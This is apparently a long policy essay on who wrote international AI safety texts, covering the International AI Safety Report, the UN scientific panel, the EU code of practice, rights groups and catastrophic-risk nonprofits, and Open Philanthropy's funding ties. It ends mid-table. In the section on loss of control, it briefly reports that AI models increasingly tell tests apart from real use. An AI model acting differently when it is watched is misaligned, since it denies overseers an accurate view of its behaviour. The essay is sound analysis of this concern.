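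In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to oversee AI, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so Bengio was free to sign. But he co-chairs the panel that assesses the evidence, and he is now calling for a particular response to it. Governments that oppose a global oversight body could use this to question the panel's next report.

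## The International AI Safety Report and its writing team

Before he co-chaired the UN panel, Bengio led another assessment of the same evidence. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and its rules forbid policy recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

A report without recommendations can still influence policy by separating risks that officials may treat as fact from those they must argue for. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), describes several harms as "already well established", including scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. For AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, it reports only that evidence is gradually emerging. A regulator who wants to cover a well-established harm can cite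 the report's 96 experts instead of having to argue that the harm exists.

The writers also describe possible remedies, which politicians may take as advice. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised its "practical approaches", among them thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments. ARC Evals had promoted the idea of stopping when a model crosses a threshold in 2023. The writers were not always strictly neutral. In the conclusion of the interim version, they wrote that the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to put resources into addressing the risks.

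### What the chair decides alone

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) states that Bengio has the final say on its scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers, who guide the writers but do not have to approve the report.

Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel. In January 2025 it had 33 members, one from each of 30 countries and one each from the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. More than half worked for governments, public agencies or international organisations. The panel comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report. If its members cannot agree, Bengio decides.

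The UK government said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired these principles. But governments approve the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, while no government can block a sentence of Bengio's report. This protects the findings from diplomatic bargaining. It also gives Bengio, who has strong public views on catastrophic risk, more control than any chair of the EU code had.

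Britain's AI Safety Institute hosts the secretariat, which compiles the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises Bengio on whom to recruit. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host. The institute tests frontier models itself, so it has a stake in how the writers describe testing. Bengio has written that the government agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and no published document shows an official changing a finding.

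The United States had a nominee on the panel as late as July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, but it is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final one.

### Writers and advisers by employer

Many of the "96 experts" behind the January 2025 edition wrote none of it. The group consisted of Bengio, 33 panel members, 32 senior advisers and 30 writers. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), lists 33 writers and 24 senior advisers. The table sorts them by the employer listed beside each name and counts the lead writers and the scientific lead as writers.

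| Employer | Writers, 2025 | Writers, 2026 | Senior advisers, 2025 | Senior advisers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 20 | 18 | 25 | 21 |
| Nonprofit, think tank or similar body | 9 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Government or intergovernmental body | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for another job during the work | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
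| Total | 30 | 33 | 32 | 24 |

No writer of either edition worked for a frontier developer. Pascale Fung, one of the two advisers who left, went to Meta, and the 2025 edition records that she contributed before taking the job.

The nonprofits' share of the writers rose only from 30 to 36 per cent, but more of the nonprofit writers came from groups that work mainly on advanced AI. In 2025 about six of the nine did, from groups such as the KIRA Center, GovAI and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development. The others came from Brookings, Demos and Humane Intelligence. By 2026 about ten of the twelve did, from groups including SaferAI, Forethought and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Emma Strubell, known for measuring AI's energy use, and Deborah Raji, known for audits of biased systems, were no longer among the writers.

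Only one writer in the 2026 edition, Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, came from an evaluation organisation. Neither edition lists METR among the writers' employers or the reviewing organisations, so evaluators' ideas reached the report mostly through other people. But the listed affiliations can mislead, as with Ben Garfinkel, who appears under the University of Oxford in 2025 although he was also GovAI's director.

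### Company comments and company evidence

Bengio (2024) deliberately excluded private-sector representatives from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* "to avoid conflicts of interest". The exclusion was incomplete because governments chose the panel. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and Mexico and the Philippines also nominated people from companies. None of these nominees worked for a frontier developer.

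In the same note, Bengio invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next report. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Eighteen, now including OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition. The number of civil society reviewers grew from 19 to 30, though these include NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association. The 2026 edition also thanks informal reviewers without giving their employers. One of them is James Manyika, the Google executive who had co-chaired the UN advisory body.

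Companies saw a consolidated draft only after outside specialists had reviewed earlier ones. The writers, chapter leads and Bengio then considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". Both editions list who commented but not what anyone asked for, so readers can't match requests to changes the way they can for parts of the EU code.

Companies have a more visible influence through the evidence. The writers put an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published, and any preprint for which at least half the authors worked for one. This disclosure is useful, and the asterisks are common. In the key findings of January 2025, the writers supported their concern about biological attacks partly by citing one company's decision to raise the risk rating of its own product from "low" to "medium".

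Bengio went further in a note that he added alone. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model it had not released. Bengio wrote that the trends behind the results "could have profound implications for AI risks", but warned that there was no public information about o3's real-world performance. Without the results, the report would have been out of date when it was published. But because Bengio asked readers to consider the risk assessments in light of them, a frontier developer's announcement shaped how readers understood the rest of the report.

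### Loss of control and bias compared

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bias, by contrast, already affects people. The contents pages of the three editions show roughly how much space each risk received.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter on risks | 27 pages | 96 pages | 52 pages |
| Loss of control | 3 pages (11%) | 10 pages (10%) | 8 pages (15%) |
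| Bias | 2 pages (7%) | 8 pages (8%) | No section |

In the first two editions, the writers gave bias and loss of control similar space but expressed very different levels of confidence about them. In January 2025 they stated flatly that AI systems "frequently display biases" by race, gender, age, disability and other characteristics, and reported new evidence of subtler forms of bias. They called loss of control a set of "hypothetical future scenarios". There was broad consensus that existing systems could not cause it, but experts' views on whether it would happen in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely.

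In 2026 the writers dropped the words "hypothetical future" from the definition, and they had some new evidence for the stronger wording. They still concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but added that the systems were improving in relevant areas and that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

The report dropped its section on bias because its scope narrowed, not because of new evidence. Bengio wrote that, "following extensive consultation", it would now cover only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the earlier edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The writers argued that careful analysis helps most where understanding is weakest. This is reasonable, but it means that a harm could be dropped because the evidence for it was good.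 They applied the principle inconsistently, keeping a section on scams, blackmail and intimate deepfakes, which they described as well documented.

The writers expected the UN scientific panel, among others, to consider the broader harms, but that panel had no members when they finished their text. An official who used only the 2026 edition to decide which risks to regulate would find eight pages on loss of control and no section on discrimination, though the writers had never withdrawn their earlier finding.

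### The dissent that Ireland's nominee recorded

The rules allow panel members who still disagree with a near-final text to have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. In the interim version, Bengio used a page headed "Differing views". Only one member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, appears on it, with two objections.

He thought the tone was excessively negative. Although the writers had said that the future of AI was not predetermined, he feared their language might suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also considered the neglect of human and fundamental rights assessments a significant omission. He asked for future editions to examine effects on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and to include regulatory approaches as well as technical ones.

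Seoighe's objections do not fit neatly into either camp in the dispute over drafters. Companies would have welcomed a more cheerful tone, while rights groups wanted more attention to fundamental rights. The January 2025 report expanded its section on bias from two pages to eight, which partly met his request for more attention to rights, but the narrower scope of the 2026 report moved in the opposite direction.

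Neither later edition has a section for differing views. The 2025 contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major", but did not say who held which position. They often described the range of expert opinion, as they did for loss of control. Policymakers can therefore see how uncertain a finding is, but not whether a government's nominee or a nonprofit researcher held the minority view.

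### How later texts used the report

The four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess closely match four sections of the January 2025 edition, on biological and chemical attacks, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control. Bengio and his lead writer, Daniel Privitera, also helped lead the drafting of the code. But the preamble of the AI Act, which lawmakers had settled by mid-2024, already mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control problems and disinformation, so the drafters did not need the report to identify these risks.

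Discrimination is a better test of the report's influence. In March 2025, the code's chairs made it an optional risk to consider, despite strong evidence of harm and about six weeks after Bengio's writers had listed bias among the well-established harms. A year later, the report adopted a boundary much like the Act's definition of systemic risk, which depends on advanced capabilities. The published texts don't show whether work on the code changed how Bengio and his colleagues saw their subject or whether they had thought this way all along.

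Summit statements draw less on the report than its origin would suggest. Bengio published the first full edition in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained afterwards that the summit should at least have addressed the security concerns the report raised, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The report had 96 contributors and, according to its disclaimer, does not represent the views of any particular one of them. The Taipei Times article incorrectly describes it as signed by more than 150 experts.

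A year later, the British government promised to showcase the second edition at the New Delhi summit, but the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration does not mention it. On security, the governments said only that deepening their understanding of the issue "remains important", and they recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States endorsed the declaration after declining to back Bengio's report. Brookings (2026) concluded that the summit had moved the international agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development, which left governments with less use for a catalogue of risks.

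### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers have relied on the report more openly than governments have. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, AI developers, governments and civil society in 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which resulted from the meeting, drew its proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK institute. It groups the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

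Companies were more directly involved in this text than in Bengio's report. Their research plans were among the starting materials, and their employees discussed the draft as participants, whereas Bengio's team asked companies to comment on a draft that others had written. The organisers revised the text over several rounds of written and spoken feedback and aimed to record points of "broad consensus". Proposals that the companies' researchers firmly opposed, or that only the companies wanted, would have had difficulty meeting that standard.

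Agreement was easier because a list of research problems does not oblige anyone to stop training a model. The list could still affect where public money goes. If governments fund the research, developers will benefit from safety methods they would otherwise have had to pay for themselves, and regulators and outside testers will benefit from better ways to check developers.

The organisers published a new version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in August 2026. Its contributors include people from GovAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Shanghai AI Lab, staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety or security institutes, and an official from India's technology ministry. Lisa Soder, who argued while at a think tank in 2025 that Europe should make outside testing compulsory, is listed as a member of the EU AI Office, which now supervises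 the companies subject to that rule.

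## Rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits in the same processes

Most of the nonprofit staff who wrote for the 2026 International AI Safety Report came from groups that work on advanced AI. Some of those groups are catastrophic-risk nonprofits, which focus mainly on large-scale harms such as engineered pandemics or loss of human control. Rights-focused civil society groups, which focus mainly on discrimination, privacy, free expression, labour and democratic rights, had been asking for a larger role in this kind of work since the Bletchley summit. They complained about both who took part and which harms the texts covered.

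### The Bletchley open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The campaign Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the main signatories, including union confederations from Britain, the United States and Europe, human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Article 19, and technology groups such as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

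The signatories objected that the workers and communities most affected by AI had little part in the summit. They also thought it focused too much on remote dangers from "systems built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm, profiled by a lender based on their postcode, or targeted by police using discredited predictive software. But they didn't ask Sunak to drop future risks, and wrote that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

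Sunak had already defended his choice of subject. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that people need not lose sleep over existential risk, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. Amnesty International's Damini Satija replied on the opening day that the agenda clearly favoured the technology industry. She noted in *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of technology* that Sunak had promoted AI tools to combat benefit fraud the week before and ignored research on how such systems discriminate.

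AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that investigates automated decisions, made a more careful objection the week after the summit. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh accepted that governments should think about new dangers. But he objected that well-resourced organisations, often connected to technology companies, were already drawing attention to frontier AI, and that catastrophes appeal to journalists anyway. He thought a government should use its influence to help people who lack power. He also saw some value in the companies' agreement to let governments test their models, provided the new institutes examined labour, data collection and environmental effects as well.

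The official guest list supports only part of the complaint about access. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 academic and civil society bodies. Five were catastrophic-risk nonprofits or close to them: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute. Five others worked mainly on rights or social harms: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, CDT and the Mozilla Foundation. AI Now and Mozilla also signed the letter.

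The AI Safety Summit's guest list did not include trade unions, Amnesty or Liberty. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, the commentator Stephanie Hare had warned that official events before the summit could not replace the expertise of unions, civil liberties groups and children's organisations. The guest list supports her criticism on unions, but her description of civil society as "noticeably absent" is an overstatement.

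The two camps' roles differed more in the months before the summit. The Taskforce had given the Alignment Research Center's co-founder a seat on its advisory board and made ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety its partners. Donelan, the technology secretary, held a roundtable with a cross-section of civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The board seat gave longer-lasting access than the roundtable, and the Taskforce's partners were helping to decide which dangers to test for.

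Critics changed the agenda somewhat. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* that the first proposal had been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". He said the government had extended it after feedback over the summer to include risks such as misinformation on a scale that might affect democratic institutions. He still thought the summit was largely about models that did not yet exist.

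### Taking part in the EU code, and leaving it

Rights groups formally took part in drafting the EU code but had little chance to contribute. Speaking was limited, and Corporate Europe Observatory reported that participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had received it. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, so a short deadline was much harder for them than for a company with a policy department. Article 19's Dinah van der Geest concluded that the organisers saw civil society's input as "secondary at best".

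Membership of the working groups did not guarantee influence either. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) belonged to three of the four groups, yet it thought the third draft had moved further from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. Two other working-group members and a former European Parliament staffer who had helped write the AI Act published their criticism in the press. In *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli argued that faulty logic had led the drafters to limit what developers must do about human rights.

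Catastrophic-risk nonprofits also did not take part in the provider workshops, but some chairs and vice-chairs came from related organisations, such as GovAI and the KIRA Center. None came from an established rights organisation, so rights groups depended on people with other specialisms to recognise the importance of their comments.

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the negotiations on the EU's AI Code of Practice on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* reports that the organisation blamed the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the industry's "overwhelming influence". Before the drafting began, its *AI and the Right to Information* (2024) had advised the EU to consult mainly independent research institutions and people who represent the public interest. The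 deadline for written comments had passed three days before the withdrawal, so the organisation missed little more than the remaining meetings.

A civil society representative who stayed in the process told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that by taking part, groups allowed the organisers to "rubber stamp" the result, but that if they left, the minimum standards might fall further. Rights groups regained some ground between the third draft and the final code, but it is hard to say whether staying or leaving worked better, because the public withdrawal, the pressure from those who stayed and the MEPs' protest all came within a few weeks of one another.

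The rights groups were divided about the final text. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, which helps people use video and technology to defend human rights, called the text more balanced than the drafts. It welcomed the broader approach to systemic risk, but thought the Commission had put the private sector's interests ahead of stronger rights protections. *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, from the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), is more critical. EPD was glad that the drafters mentioned democratic processes and harmful manipulation, but wanted them to name specific threats to elections and ways of reducing them.

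Catastrophic-risk nonprofits got more of what they wanted than rights groups did. Three of the four mandatory risks are central to the nonprofits' work, and the Future of Life Institute got compulsory outside testing. Rights groups got only the general duty to look for other risks. The AI Act's preamble explains only part of this difference. It named the dangers that matter most to the catastrophic-risk groups, but it also named harmful bias.

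### A treaty that only states could draft

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and, unlike most international AI safety texts, binds the countries that ratify it. Because the convention deals with the rights groups' own subject, one might expect them to have had better access to the negotiations.

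The committee in charge admitted observers from civil society, universities and industry. But in January 2023 it passed the drafting to a group open only to states that might join the convention. Observers could comment when drafts came back to the full committee, but they could not attend the states' negotiations over the wording.

This rule excluded companies' observers as well as charities. In Brussels, by contrast, only the companies had regular private workshops with the EU code's drafters. Excluding both groups may be fairer than excluding one, though a large company can lobby negotiating governments at home more easily than a small charity can. A process devoted to human rights can still exclude human rights organisations from the drafting, so a focus on catastrophic risk is not the only reason they lose access.

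Rights groups have since used the convention in other disputes. Several signed CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen about the EU code's third draft. They cited the convention among existing frameworks that, in their view, link risks to fundamental rights with how developers train and adjust a model. They were responding to the idea that only companies building products on top of a model need to worry about such risks.

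### Staff and money

The available figures do not compare the two camps directly. Marsh wrote that technology companies had spent €113 million lobbying the EU in the year before the summit, while the European AI & Society Fund spent roughly €2 million a year on advocacy for human rights, democracy and civic society. The companies' figure is about 56 times the fund's, but it covers EU lobbying in general, and the fund is only one of the rights groups' backers, although AlgorithmWatch counts it among the main ones.

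The largest published sum on the catastrophic-risk side is $336 million. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) report in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed this amount to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They give no period for the spending. Spread over ten years, it would come to more than $33 million a year, or some 15 times the rights fund's annual budget. The comparison is uneven, because the larger sum paid for research and the smaller one for advocacy. Still, the difference suggests that the catastrophic-risk field can support many more specialists, and governments recruit from people who already have expertise.

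Both rights groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits were short of staff in Brussels. An employee of a nonprofit focused on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology firms had more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. EPD says that only 11 per cent of participants in the EU code represented civil society and nearly half represented industry, although it gives no source. If those shares refer to the nearly 400 approved organisations, about 44 came from civil society. The shares are compatible with Google's complaint about the process, since Google was counting only model developers, and industry also includes the many firms that use other companies' models.

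### The argument that catastrophic risk displaces present harm

Loi and his colleagues at AlgorithmWatch gave one of the fullest versions of this argument. They criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions, and the use of expected value, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. For example, a 1 per cent chance of preventing a trillion future lives counts as a loss of 10 billion lives. That is more than the number of people now alive, so by this calculation no harm confined to the present could be as important.

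Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are guesses. Nobody can observe how often superintelligent AI causes extinction, so surveys of researchers collect personal judgements. They also think the method favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. They argue that a chain from human rights violations through the decay of democracy to a government unable to handle a crisis might be just as dangerous, but is much harder to model.

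In their view, this focus suits AI companies because it costs them nothing in the near term. Their profits are safe as long as AI remains controllable, and won't matter if it doesn't. Companies can also appear responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for the harm they are doing now.

The companies' lobbying over the EU code supports part of this. Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk to assess, and Microsoft later asked the same for manipulation. Both risks arise in ordinary products that companies already sell. But the two companies also objected to compulsory outside testing, which suggests that rules on frontier risk burden them too. Concern about frontier models can also disrupt companies' business in other ways. In June 2026, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for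 18 days.

No summit declaration ranks risks by the number of future lives at stake, and the British government warned in its 2023 annex on future risks against neglecting clear present harms in favour of unpredictable ones. Some drafters may still have reasoned privately in the way Loi and colleagues describe.

There is better evidence for a more ordinary kind of displacement, where drafters reuse an existing document and keep its omissions. The joint letter's signatories quoted the EU code's chairs, who wanted to make compliance easy by adopting a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs had mentioned made no serious attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse content.

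Those frameworks follow a type of policy that ARC Evals proposed in 2023 and Anthropic limited to catastrophes. Companies published more of them after the Seoul summit, and the chairs then used them as a starting point for a legal compliance tool. Each step seemed practical, and because the format already left out discrimination, nobody had to argue that it mattered less than loss of control. This history supports the displacement argument better than the philosophy of longtermism does, and the format was the evaluation nonprofits' own idea.

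Discrimination could still have been added without removing another risk, since companies could have assessed five named risks as well as four. The chairs gave legal reasons for leaving it out of the mandatory part of the third draft, and companies also lobbied to exclude it. The priorities of safety researchers were therefore only one of several possible reasons for its exclusion.

### When both camps opposed the companies

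The joint letter's signatories went beyond the usual rights groups. Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT Europe, 5Rights and the European Writers' Council signed it, as did Pour Demain and The Future Society, which work on the governance of advanced AI and are hard to classify as either rights groups or catastrophic-risk nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute did not sign, but its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, made a similar complaint when he told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's attempt to be friendly to business was disproportionately benefiting the largest technology companies.

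One argument in the letter helps explain why the two camps needed each other. If a company could choose which rights risks to consider, its external assessors would examine only those risks. The safety groups wanted outside testing, but the public would then learn nothing from it about harms the company preferred to ignore. WITNESS, a rights group, had also asked the Commission to keep third-party evaluation as the default, so both camps had reason to want outside assessors with a wide remit.

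The signatories also quoted the list of established harms in the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Bengio, was helping to write the code they were criticising. Rights groups could therefore support their case with a text from the safety field. The report's thorough account of present harms also weakens the claim that safety experts always push such harms aside.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two sets of concerns are broadly compatible. They describe the usual picture of two hostile camps, which they label Ethics and Alignment, as a caricature. People in both camps want strong regulation, distrust companies' promises about responsibility, worry about competition between developers and support many of the same policy proposals. The camps' most important disagreement is about how likely AI systems are to escape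 human control, which leads to disagreements about urgency, money and whether the other side is acting in good faith.

Organisations can support the same clause for different reasons. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Researchers concerned with present harms criticised the letter for giving too much attention to speculative dangers. Yet in 2024 Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, made a similar demand out of concern for reliable information. It recommended that the EU regulate the pace of AI development and help to end the AI arms race.

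Loi and colleagues accept that research on present and future harms could, in theory, inform each other. They object that a method built to make extinction outweigh everything else leaves nothing to negotiate. This is a strong objection to an organisation that sets all its priorities that way, but it applies less to one that supports outside testing because companies should not assess their own work. Members of the alliance over the third draft did not have to agree on how to rank the risks. Their disagreement would return if drafters had room for only one camp's demands, and in the final EU code the safety groups' demands fared better.

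### The UN panel's priorities

In July 2026, a week after the UN scientific panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden again raised the question of how to rank AI risks. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was unclear why the panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and that it had treated the widespread harms and inequalities of existing systems much more thinly. They observed that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

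The critics objected to the panel's method and did not accuse those members of bad faith. They argued that without an account of how the panel had chosen and ranked its topics, readers could not tell whether the emphasis reflected a considered judgement or simply who was on the panel. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not opposed to the idea itself.

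Tucker and colleagues also linked the emphasis to the panel's evidence. The panel had warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on benchmark results and forecasts from developers or people close to them. Developers measure capabilities constantly, so a review based on the available measurements will cover the frontier at length. The critics also thought the panel had focused on the weakness of untested governance frameworks instead of building on existing instruments, including the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. They feared this could push states towards abrupt interventions at officials' discretion, and cited the order against Anthropic's models as an example.

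The panel's consensus rule, which Ressa had described to reporters, is only a partial explanation. It determines which findings the panel admits but not how much space each one gets, so it does not easily explain why well-documented harms such as discrimination received thinner treatment. The panel can fairly say that it did not ignore these harms, since it covered human rights and child safety.

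The panel's choice matters more because the 2026 International AI Safety Report, also led by Bengio, has no section on bias, partly because its writers were counting on the UN panel to cover it. If Tucker and colleagues are right about the panel's first report, officials could have two international assessments that give discrimination less attention than the Safety Report's January 2025 edition did. The panel could correct this in the fuller report it plans for 2027. Tucker and colleagues have asked it to publish, by the time that report comes out, how it selects its priorities and what it does when members disagree.

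## Shared funders, careers and assumptions

Some critics go beyond Tucker and colleagues' point about the UN panel's priorities and allege that one small community, funded by the same few donors, has repeatedly written international AI safety texts.

This allegation combines three claims that need different evidence. Dated grants to drafters or their employers can show that the experts shared funders. To show that they shared beliefs, a critic has to establish what they think and how they came to think it, because people can agree without sharing a donor. To show that those beliefs favour AI companies, a critic has to find clauses in the texts that companies wanted, or omissions that suited them, and show that the drafters' beliefs explain these better than lobbying or legal advice does.

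### People who served on more than one body

Outside experts worked on the texts mainly through five bodies: the British Taskforce, the UN advisory body, the chairs of the EU code for general-purpose AI, the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel. At least six people served on two or more of these, according to official biographies and membership lists.

| Person | Confirmed roles |
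|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce advisory board; chair of the Safety Report; chair of an EU code working group; co-chair of the UN panel |
| Marietje Schaake | UN advisory body; chair of an EU code working group |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Taskforce researcher; EU code vice-chair |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer of the Safety Report; EU code vice-chair |
| Nuria Oliver | Adviser to the Safety Report; EU code co-chair |
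| Hiroaki Kitano | UN advisory body; Japan's nominee to the Safety Report's panel |

The Taskforce's board had seven members, the UN advisory body 39, the EU code 13 chairs and vice-chairs, the January 2025 Safety Report 96 contributors and the UN panel 40. With Rajkumar, who was on the Taskforce's staff, and with everyone counted once, the total is roughly 190 people, of whom the six are about 3 per cent. Six is a minimum, because checking every adviser to the Safety Report against the two UN lists could find more.

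The overlap is much greater among the people who ran the drafting. Five of the EU code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs (38 per cent) are in the table. Including Alexander Zacherl, who helped build the British institute that replaced the Taskforce, would raise the count to six. Much of the impression that the same people are everywhere comes from Bengio, who led or helped to lead three of the five bodies and advised a fourth.

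The six people are not all from the AI safety field. Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament, and Kitano was Sony's chief technology officer. The closest group is Bengio and his two EU code vice-chairs, Rajkumar and Privitera. The table is therefore evidence about a small circle that led the work on risk, but not about the drafters as a whole.

### Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

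Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that critics mention most often, made the grants at issue here before it became Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded the organisation and have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook.

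Open Philanthropy's best-documented tie to a frontier developer is a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid at $10 million a year for three years. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), it wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work.

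Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to OpenAI because it was one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and employed leading researchers. It reasoned that if such AI arrived soon, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that the partnership would make safety research more respectable and improve careers in it, and it offered to connect OpenAI with the "risk-focused AI community", including other organisations it funded. Critics who say Open Philanthropy wanted to create a community can cite its own statement that much of its other work on AI aimed to build "a general field and culture".

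The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano later advised the Taskforce, and the Amodeis went on to lead Anthropic.

Both sides of the dispute can cite the grant as evidence. A donor that takes a board seat to oversee a company's safety work is trying to restrain the company. But this donor had also decided that its best chance of reducing risk depended on OpenAI remaining important.

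Open Philanthropy's connections to Anthropic involved investment as well as philanthropy. Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members, and Karnofsky was by then married to Daniela Amodei, its president.

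The people involved rejected the suggestion of self-interest. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that the OpenAI grant had not bought any equity. Moskovitz's pledge answers the charge of personal enrichment, but if he keeps it, Anthropic's commercial success will increase the money available for grants, so organisations that depend on those grants could gain indirectly.

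Karnofsky is the most direct link between these ties and an international text. In 2023 he helped ARC Evals with the framing and language of its responsible scaling proposal, and Anthropic, where his wife was president, adopted such a policy the same month ARC Evals published the proposal. The idea of stopping at a threshold later appeared in the Seoul commitments. A critic could reasonably object that so few people were involved at each step. But ARC Evals was asking Anthropic to accept a possible pause in its own work, which would be a strange way to favour his wife's employer unless Anthropic wanted to be seen making the promise.

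Ties like these have become harder for outsiders to find. Open Philanthropy says in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that it generally stopped publishing such relationships in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI page, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It said that some of them had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It asked staff who investigated grants to list relatives, partners, close friends and former employers at least once a year, and its lawyers used their answers to list material conflicts. This process may have protected individual decisions from bias, but the public could not check it.

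### Grants to organisations near the texts

Politico traced Open Philanthropy's grants to American policy organisations, while The Citizens looked for grants to Taskforce members. The table includes only recipients with a documented link to work on an international text.

| Recipient | Grants | Link to the texts | Who reported the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Employed Christiano, later on the Taskforce's board | Open Philanthropy |
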